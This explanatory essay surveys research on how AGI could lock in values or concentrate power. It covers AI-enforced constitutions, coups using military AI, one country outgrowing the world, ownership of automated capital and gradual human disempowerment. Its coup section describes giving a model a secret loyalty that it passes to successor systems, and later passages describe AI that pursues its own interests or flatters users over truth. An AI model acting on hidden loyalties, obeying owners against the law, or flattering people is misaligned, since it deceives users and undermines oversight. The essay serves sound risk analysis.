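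Everyday staff would return to a well-tested state as often as their jobs allowed. Those who needed years of experience would work under supervisors who had spent less time on whatever might change their minds. An AI engineer, for example, might need approval for every new design from copies of itself that had thought about the subject much less. Most staff wouldn't need a perfect understanding of democracy. They would only need to want to do what the central interpreters would say, and to ask when unsure. That's easier to check, and it stops distant branches from slowly developing rival interpretations. (If the staff are conscious, treating them like this could be a moral disaster, but that might not stop an unscrupulous founder.)

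The institution also has to distinguish drift from ordinary learning. One warning sign of drift is that an original, given a fair summary of the newer view, is confident that this view breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. Another is that copies reach different conclusions only because they were given the same arguments in a different order.

A majority vote among copies of an AI system can correct random errors, but not errors caused by a flaw in their shared design. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a question triggers such a flaw, adding more copies can't bring the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. For example, the AI systems of a civilisation devoted to creating happiness might all accept a clever argument for switching to a kind of happy mind that needs fewer resources. If the argument is wrong and the new minds feel nothing, a vote among those systems won't reveal the mistake.

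A cautious institution could refuse to consider dangerous arguments, choose a safe second-best option when it couldn't resolve a dilemma without them, and even stop doing philosophy. But it would have to recognise dangerous arguments without being persuaded by them, and new technology tends to raise new philosophical questions, as the example of copied voters shows. It could also stop developing new technology, but then it might never leave Earth.

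The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough, but AI systems could also be restored from backups and tested in thousands of simulations, which firms can't do with their founders or employees. Software rots largely because the systems around it change, and an institution that ran the world would have some control over those changes.

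Moral reflection could also undermine the argument. If there are moral truths that careful reasoners eventually find, institutions with very different starting values might end up doing much the same thing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that many different values could then last only in institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions, and they hope such institutions would be rare. In that case, an institution's starting values would matter less than whether it allowed the investigation.

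### Surviving disasters and enemies

An institution whose goals never change can still be destroyed. Ord estimates the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at around 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so an institution meant to last that long has to be more resilient than humanity. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI-run institution would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. They also don't catch diseases. Changes in the sun will kill all complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, but that leaves plenty of time to settle elsewhere.

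The argument about human enemies assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build more loyal AI systems than there are people and assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching everyone alive would have cost around $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has been falling by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and AGI would probably make the world much richer.

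Much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. On this point, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised.

Hanson isn't convinced that any one power will become dominant. He thinks MacAskill's book offers only one scenario that could lead to this, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he finds that scenario unlikely. MacAskill thinks one country, company or alliance is reasonably likely to dominate the world in the decades after AGI.

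In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky also thinks competition is the source of change most likely to survive. Advanced technology could remove ageing, generational turnover, natural shocks and much of the chaos that limits governments today, but rival societies could still attack one another. Karnofsky suggests three ways this competition might end. The first society to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He says he is "far from confident" in this reasoning.

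Finnveden and colleagues don't need any of this to happen, because they claim only that such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. That condition makes the claim easier to defend, but it also makes the claim of little help in estimating the chance of lock-in while the powers are still competing.

Aliens are the only rivals that complete control over humanity could not rule out. Hanson expects us to meet competing civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he says that "forever" isn't at issue. Finnveden and colleagues also expect such a meeting to be billions of years away. Lock-in that ended when aliens arrived could still matter enormously, because a billion years is a thousand times longer than the entire future in the worked example.

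### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues describe their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they can't show that they have found every possible source of change.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* expresses most confidence about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to give up growth and invention could survive that long and would face few new questions that could change its values. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel and no unforeseen dangers in the universe. Leaving aliens aside, the paper judges it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and argues that there is fairly robust support for at least a 20% chance that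 this is feasible.

These are all judgements about what could be done. On whether anyone would do it, Finnveden and colleagues note that a society has many chances to enter a stable state and few to leave one. If the chance of entering one is 0.1% each year, the chance of having entered one is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. The yearly chance might instead fall to almost zero, but if it stayed there permanently, that would itself be a kind of stability.

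Leaders may also have a selfish reason to want very stable institutions. If AI compresses decades of inventions and wars into a year or two, people who only want to live out their lives in safety will need governments far more stable than today's. Once they have built those governments, making them last much longer may take little extra effort, which is one way short-term rule could become permanent.

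### AI-enforced constitutions and treaties

MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant power could use these methods to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would either put the AGI in charge of the country or build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings in disputed cases. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't drifted.

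MacAskill compares consulting stored copies of an institution's founders to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. But by 1791 Madison and Hamilton were arguing about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, so an institution that stored several founders would also need a way to settle their disagreements.

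Two countries could make a treaty permanent in much the same way, even if neither dominated the world. Each would build its military and police AI to uphold the treaty, and each would have to verify that the other had done so. Verification would require a much better understanding of the inner workings of AI systems than anyone has now. But countries sometimes fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts, and a treaty enforced by both countries' AI would remove that reason. The countries could also give the treaty an end date.

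A lasting institution could allow change through a democratic vote or a process of moral reflection and resist every other kind, though it might need much the same machinery as a rigid one to stop anyone from abolishing the vote. In an interview with Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses forever, because they might contain errors that we can't yet see.

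Hanson thinks that even the flexible version is dangerous, because a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect debate about values might also be strong enough to stop those values from changing. This is a good objection, because the AI systems that guard an amendment procedure could just as easily guard a constitution without one, depending on who wrote their instructions.

### Long lives, designed preferences and self-modification

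Values could also last because the people who hold them don't die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might not protect him from disloyalty, because human goals are partly selfish, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, and the copies could end up in conflict. They might even be more dangerous to him than his real colleagues were. An AI that shared his political aims but had no ambitions of its own would serve him better.

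Long lives could slow change in free societies too. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that ageless professors may be a bigger problem than ageless dictators, and suggested term limits, perhaps of a century in any one job. He described the evidence as mixed for Planck's view that new scientific ideas win acceptance as older scientists die, since some scientific revolutions have succeeded while the older generation was still alive.

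Values could outlast the people who now hold them if those people design their successors to share them. After AGI, most new minds will probably be designed AI systems, and MacAskill thinks parents will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too.

People might also make their own values permanent. Today we can change our beliefs and desires only clumsily, by changing our friends or our reading, or through meditation or drugs. A digital person could edit them directly, and advances in neuroscience might eventually let biological humans do the same. A religious zealot could remove their own ability to doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. MacAskill thinks this might not be limited to extremists, since a community could pressure ordinary members to make their disgust at some unpopular view permanent.

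Some of these changes would last because the people who made them would not want to undo them. Someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to, will probably never reverse that choice. One such person may do little harm, but if a few people hold most of the world's power for thousands of years, the beliefs they decide to stop questioning could matter a great deal.

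## How AI could leave lasting power with a few people

Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to help. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, officials can delay carrying out orders, and workers can strike. Even a dictator has to keep his closest allies content. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators share power only because their allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of changes of leader in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military, according to a review by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016).

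Large undertakings need willing people too. The researcher Rose Hadshar points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Someone has to persuade those people that the work is worth doing, or at least not wrong. AI systems that obey whoever runs them could do the same work without being persuaded. Governments might also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who today pay taxes and do the work. If AI companies provided most government revenue, citizens would have little to bargain with besides their votes.

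The argument depends heavily on AI being obedient. An AI soldier that refused illegal orders would limit a ruler as much as a human soldier does, and perhaps more, since nobody could bribe or frighten it.

### Seizing a government

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, is about how a small group might use AI to seize power. Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours describes several ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. In the simplest, the armed forces train their systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might instead give a model a secret loyalty. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until systems that shared it were running in the army and the civil service. A country or company with a big lead in hacking might take over other people's military systems or disable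 them.

People plotting a coup might not need many machines, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record is weaker evidence about armies of obedient machines than about armies made up mostly of people. Plotters would also have to trust their AI. If they suspected that it had goals of its own, they might reasonably fear that it would turn on them.

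A group could also end up in charge without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a United States where elections continue and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. A handful of oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and what to invest in, and people accept this arrangement because they are getting rich.

A person or group that seized one government would still face all the others. To control the long-run future, their country would probably need to dominate the rest, or at least hold out against them.

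### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether a country could get such a lead without attacking anyone, just by growing its economy faster than others.

At the moment, being big doesn't make a country grow faster. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 2% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. AGI might change this, because a country could spend its output on AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more AI and robots. In Davidson's simplest model, a country whose output starts at Y₀ has, after t years, an output of

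Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then k times the country's current output, so bigger countries grow faster. Suppose that one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and that k is 0.001, so they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years they have reached 600 and 100. Eighteen months later they are at 6,000 and about 118. (Soon after that, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so nobody should take it literally for long.)

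Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges. The simple model also leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would need more than half of world output before it could stop trading with other countries and still outgrow them. The United States might be able to reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would pass 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

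Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In one of Davidson's examples, everyone's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, a country might accept a year or two of lower output in return for permanent dominance. It could also reduce trade gradually to avoid a sudden fall.

Copying is a bigger obstacle to keeping a lead. The leader has to invent new technologies, while other countries can buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's own companies would probably spread much of the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could make a lot of money by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US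 government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales, including sales to friendly democracies.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying will become much rarer once AI systems have replaced the people who know the secrets. That might protect designs, but it wouldn't stop anyone from examining products sold abroad.

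Other countries could keep copying the leader and still end up with a small share of world output if they copy too slowly. A country that adopts everything five years after the leader has an income about 14% below the leader's when both grow at 3% a year. When both grow at 50% a year, the leader is more than seven times richer. In the central scenario of a model by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, delayed adoption of AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

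Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Its members might worry about the precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal traders can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or its members might use AI to make binding promises not to split.

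A dominant bloc could still have hundreds of millions of voters, so its dominance wouldn't by itself leave power with a few people. But a group that had already seized the American government might find it easier than an elected government would to block the spread of technology, since it would have more control over companies and be less reluctant to exclude other democracies.

### Owning the machines

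Ownership could also concentrate power, without anyone seizing a government or shutting out foreigners. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

Equipment isn't much use without workers. As the rich accumulated more equipment, each piece earned less and workers became more valuable, so capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that could do everything people do could operate the equipment themselves. Adding more robots would then lower returns less quickly, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

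Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it's 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households owned 54% of those shares in 2023. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would be of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel think that if everyone saved at the same rate and got the same returns after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

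Few things would reverse this concentration of wealth. Poor people couldn't make a fortune by working or by starting a company if AI did both better. Heirs would lose their money mainly by spending it, and families could set up trusts to prevent that. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to give underused workers better equipment.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot, but thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme assumptions. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at every task, capital would have to accumulate without limit to reach that share. Investors will keep adding capital only if the return covers their equipment's loss of value and compensates them for waiting. Fast progress makes AI better at replacing workers, but it also makes existing AI lose value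 faster. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3% for waiting, the next machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of all income.

A return of 33% may not be hard to reach at first. Davidson thinks a fully automated economy might eventually double in weeks, which would mean returns well above that. Albrecht has a stronger case for doubting that returns could stay so high forever, since land or energy might run short. But the dispute over the last 20% matters less for power than for economic theory. If all capital income were divided the way American households' stock holdings are, the richest 1% would get about 16% of national income from capital when capital's share was 30%, and about 43% when it was 80%. Still, 1% of Americans is more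 than three million people, so ownership would have to become far more concentrated before a handful of them could rule through wealth alone.

### Turning short rule into permanent rule

People who gained power by any of these routes might at first be able to hold it for only a few years. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that this could be enough to lead to lasting power. For example, leaders of a world government who were very likely to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process could begin before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent, as long as the rulers get that technology before they lose power.

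Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The risks in the table are invented for illustration. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so six periods last 630 years and 17 last about 1.3 million.

| Chance of losing power | Still in power after 630 years | After 1.3 million years | Indefinitely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% in every decade | about 0.1% | almost zero | zero |
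| 10% in every period | 53% | 17% | zero |
| 10% in the first period, halving each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, almost all the danger comes in the first four periods, or 150 years. A regime that survives them has about a 99% chance of lasting indefinitely. Even the middle row is optimistic, because it applies the same 10% risk to longer and longer periods. The 17th lasts more than 650,000 years, so the risk is only about 1 in 6 million per year. A regime has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risks for all future periods add up to a finite total. A constant 10% per period adds up without limit, so the regime always fails in the end.

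The early part of this process has some precedent. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the ruler's allies can still threaten a coup, from established ones, where he has taken so much power from them that the threat has faded. This evidence covers decades, so it doesn't show that a few people could keep power for thousands of years.

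Rulers might keep extending their power without having planned to. They could start with surveillance that was necessary to stop people from making bioweapons, and then find that it also protected them from their opponents. Whatever they valued, staying in power would help them promote it. As MacAskill points out, democrats and fascists alike could think it reckless to step down if they feared the other side would take over.

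People who hold lasting power could come to protect particular laws as well as their own positions. MacAskill suggests that the American Founding Fathers may turn out to have started such a process. The liberal values in the US Constitution have lasted, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States is the first country to build superintelligent AI, and that AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long run.

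### What the rulers might be like

MacAskill expects people who fight their way to world dictatorship to be more likely than average to have the "dark tetrad" of personality traits (sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). He worries that such a person might torture enemies for entertainment. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards that view, partly because people are more likely than AI to be vengeful or sadistic. He presents this as a rough note, and adds that an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to align AI had failed badly.

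This selection effect should be strongest for coups. Inheriting a large block of shares doesn't require much ruthlessness, and in Trammell and Patel's scenario the people who end up owning the most started rich and saved patiently.

A well-meaning ruler could still do a lot of harm by never improving their moral views. People often improve theirs because others disagree and expect an answer. A dictator wouldn't have to answer anyone and could avoid hearing objections. Rule by one person also removes the chance to bargain. When groups with different moral views share power, each can often get what it cares about most by giving way on something else.

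But a secure ruler might behave better than an insecure one. Autocrats jail critics and torture dissidents partly to stay in power, so someone who couldn't lose power would have less reason to do either. Davidson thinks a ruler with amazing technology and plenty of everything might act more morally once their position was safe. In a rich enough world, it would cost them almost nothing to make everyone else rich. They might also reflect for a long time, or give up power. MacAskill accepts that both are possible, though he thinks a dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely.

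No ruler has ever been completely secure, so history can't settle whether such a ruler would treat people well. The case for optimism is strongest for the subjects' material comfort, which would take only a small share of the ruler's resources to provide. It is weaker for questions on which the ruler is sincerely mistaken. For example, a ruler who believed that digital minds couldn't suffer might treat every human generously for a million years and never check whether that belief was true.

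### Whether power is already concentrating

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. 80,000 Hours puts the combined wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion, but notes that no country earned more than a quarter of world output, no company earned as much as 1%, and global income inequality was falling. Most people can't invest in private companies, which hold 19% of corporate capital in the United States, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect that share to keep rising, and much of the new wealth from AI is in such companies. But the rise began long before the AI boom, so AI can't be its main cause.

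METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026, which suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If this feedback becomes strong enough, one developer could pull far ahead in capabilities, unless its rivals speed up as much. So far, copying has helped rivals keep up. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by adopting and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing the model with a graph of how its performance rose as it used more computing power.

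Competition between developers doesn't guarantee that everyone else has access to the best systems. Companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, and they may do this more often as models become more dangerous. Likewise, several well-matched countries could prevent any one of them from ruling the world, but a few people could still rule each one.

Democracies might adapt. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, so they have good reason to prevent it if they notice it in time. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in some ways, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But it would also be easier to avoid. If investments earned 100% a year, an owner could have twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year by redirecting new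 investment. At 5% a year, that would take around a decade. Albrecht adds that as long as workers still matter, a tax on capital would lower their wages, because investors would build less.

Taxes also depend on the public keeping some political power. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed for production might still have influence if they could cause enough destruction, though they hope not enough to ruin the world. A reader of their essay replies that a weapon like an engineered virus threatens people much more than a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, it would give the state a reason to want fewer people around. That reply seems right, so the public would have to rely mostly on the law, and on whether the AI systems running the army and the government would obey it rather than their owners.

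## How competition could change what civilisation values

Competition could leave civilisation with values that nobody chose. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025), answers that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

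In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined competition among digital minds that could copy themselves quickly and replace their own parts. These minds might hand more and more of their thinking to standard software that did it better, until the economy was busier than ever but nobody in it was conscious. Or they might stay conscious but lose play, humour and friendship, because copies that did nothing but work would multiply faster. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of mind multiply fastest.

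Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, used the term "value erosion" for the loss of things people value under competitive pressure. Companies racing to build AI have a reason to skimp on safety if it slows them down. Dafoe argued that the same is true of anything people value that puts those who protect it at a competitive disadvantage, and suggested privacy and relative equality as possible examples today. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, applied the idea to digital workers. If one country bans their mistreatment and another doesn't, business may move to the second.

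Competition can also protect some of what people value. Parents pay extra for safe car seats, so manufacturers compete to make them safer. A value is most at risk when protecting it is expensive and those who benefit can't pay, as would be true of digital workers who owned nothing.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that one way of life has 90% of the world's resources and its rival has 10%. The larger group grows one percentage point a year more slowly, perhaps because its members take more leisure or refuse to use some kinds of AI. If the starting ratio between them is r₀ (here 9) and the gap in growth rates is g, the ratio after t years is

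r(t) = r₀e^(−gt)

The two groups are equal in size after ln(r₀)/g years, where r₀ is the starting ratio of the slower-growing group to the faster one and g is the difference between their growth rates. With a starting ratio of 9 and growth rates of 2% and 3% a year, this takes about 220 years. After another 220 years the groups have swapped their starting shares, and 1,000 years from the start the slower group has about 0.04% of the total. If AI makes all growth ten times faster, so that the rates are 20% and 30%, the groups are equal after about 22 years.

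| Starting share of the slower group | Years until equal, 1-point gap | Years until equal, 10-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 220 | 22 |
| 99% | 460 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 69 |

A bigger head start helps the slower-growing group surprisingly little. That group may also not notice that anything is wrong, because it never gets poorer. If it grows at 2% and its rival at 3%, it will be 81 times richer when its rival catches up than it was at the start.

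The calculation assumes that each group's wealth stays with people or machines who share its values. If the faster-growing group's children admire the slower group and join it, the faster group's way of life may not spread. The calculation also assumes that nobody coordinates to stop the process and that the slower group's disadvantage is permanent.

That last assumption is easy to overlook. If the slower group lost a tenth of its resources once and then grew as fast as its rival, the ratio would fall from 9 to 8.1 and stay there. Even a permanent cost may do little harm if it doesn't grow with the group's wealth. Suppose both groups earn 5% a year on their investments, and the larger one spends a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of its starting wealth, on keeping its human members comfortable. This slows its growth by one percentage point in the first year, but the cost soon becomes trivial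 relative to its wealth. The ratio settles at 7.2, and the group permanently keeps about 88% of the total wealth. Rich groups can therefore afford some inefficiency. Selection is a much bigger problem for people who want to keep spending a fixed share of their wealth on what they value.

Wealth may be temporary. Assadi points out that if there is a limit to what anyone can produce from fixed resources, population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence. AI systems could reach that point much sooner because they can copy themselves quickly. Beren Millidge discussed this worry in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, tracing it to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. When everyone is struggling to survive, values that don't help them survive tend to disappear. A group could avoid this if it limited its own numbers and could defend what it owned.

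### How institutions could stop needing people

The competition discussed so far is between groups with different values. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people in general could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if every AI system does roughly what its users ask. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe without any AI seizing control.

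In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP and workers' pay is around 60%. People do most of the work and buy most of the output, so firms serve them to make money, whether or not anyone there cares about them. If AI made better and faster investment decisions than people, a firm that let it act alone would take business from a firm where a manager approved each decision. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to do, which would give employers another reason to automate. Once most people had lost their wages, they would have less to spend, and firms would focus more on whoever was still buying.

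Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run industries have bid up the price of land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it usually disappears with them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading without any thriving human community behind it. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave moody or hostile replies. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. After a few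 lines of prompting, some models from other companies then produced replies in the same character.

The state's need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials could fade in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those funded by oil, which are often less responsive to their citizens. An AI-funded state could keep holding elections while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, explain existing ones and check whether other AI systems were following the law.

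Even a healthy state could create new problems by trying to repair a failing economy. If wages disappear, it can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it also gains power over what they see. Companies, meanwhile, can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

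This process could begin before AI can run anything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still do part of it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that losing influence would be a permanent catastrophe only if people also had no realistic way of ever getting it back. The best argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they wouldn't get it back is that AI-run police could predict and prevent the kind of protests that have forced governments to listen in the past. That seems plausible for an authoritarian state, but it's less clear why voters in a rich democracy couldn't reverse course at some point as their influence declined.

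### Owners, governments and competing AI systems

Davidson gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that humans as a group can keep an income even if they lose their wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest for them, and as the main customers for culture they can refuse to pay for whatever makes their lives worse. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%.

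Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way while a few owners and officials kept it. But he doesn't see why the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies would keep competing until they had all lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that everyone losing power with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

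Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state that keeps enforcing them, and that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the British king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. Government AI might likewise serve the institution instead of the person in charge of it. Kulveit also thinks consumers are a weak check on culture, because culture shapes what they want.

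Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a takeover. The objection to the example is fair, but it doesn't show that today's owners would keep control of institutions they no longer understood. Overall, the case that most people could lose influence is considerably stronger than the case that everyone could.

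Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. People who hand over more control get ahead, and they adopt ideologies that justify it, such as the belief that AI successors deserve to inherit the future. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the gains to its own worthless projects. Nobody is about to die, so leaders never feel enough pressure to cooperate. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected but still unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and they might no longer die.

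He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Whether they have enough time depends on the growth gap, and 22 years is not long for rivals to negotiate a treaty. People's loss of influence might also be less steady than either side assumes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while this happens. Mass unemployment could easily interrupt that progress if angry voters elected governments that restricted AI.

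Governments could require human oversight of important decisions or tax AI revenue to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't.

Researchers also disagree about how much competition constrains governments' choices. At a workshop in July 2025, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Dafoe arguing that technological competition has sometimes pushed states to protect their own citizens less. Liam Patell responded with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states are competing. Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed an especially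 plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. According to the organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

Two formal models from November 2026 describe AI systems that pursue their own interests. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, people get a larger share of the gains when several AI systems bid for their cooperation. But once AI no longer needs people, their cooperation has no value to it, however many systems there are. Even AI systems that care about people may give them too little, because each would prefer another system to provide for them.

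*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* suggests that selection could favour people for a while. If AI systems sometimes fail and people choose which ones to restore, the systems that treat people well are more likely to survive. This advantage shrinks as AI learns to restore itself, or as AI systems become too numerous for people to help. Neither development threatens the owners Davidson describes if they can make AI serve them instead of itself, so the outcome depends heavily on alignment.

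### Letting AI compete while people think

In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard to protect their children doesn't have to be good at fighting. Likewise, people could become useless as workers but still have AI that competes on behalf of their values.

If this worked perfectly, every value system would compete equally well, an idea that Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose someone who is trying to maximise happiness competes with an AI that is trying to maximise paperclips. Both need resources first, and they can gather and defend them in the same way. They differ only in what they finally do with them. The growth gap would then be zero, and a group that started with 90% would keep 90%.

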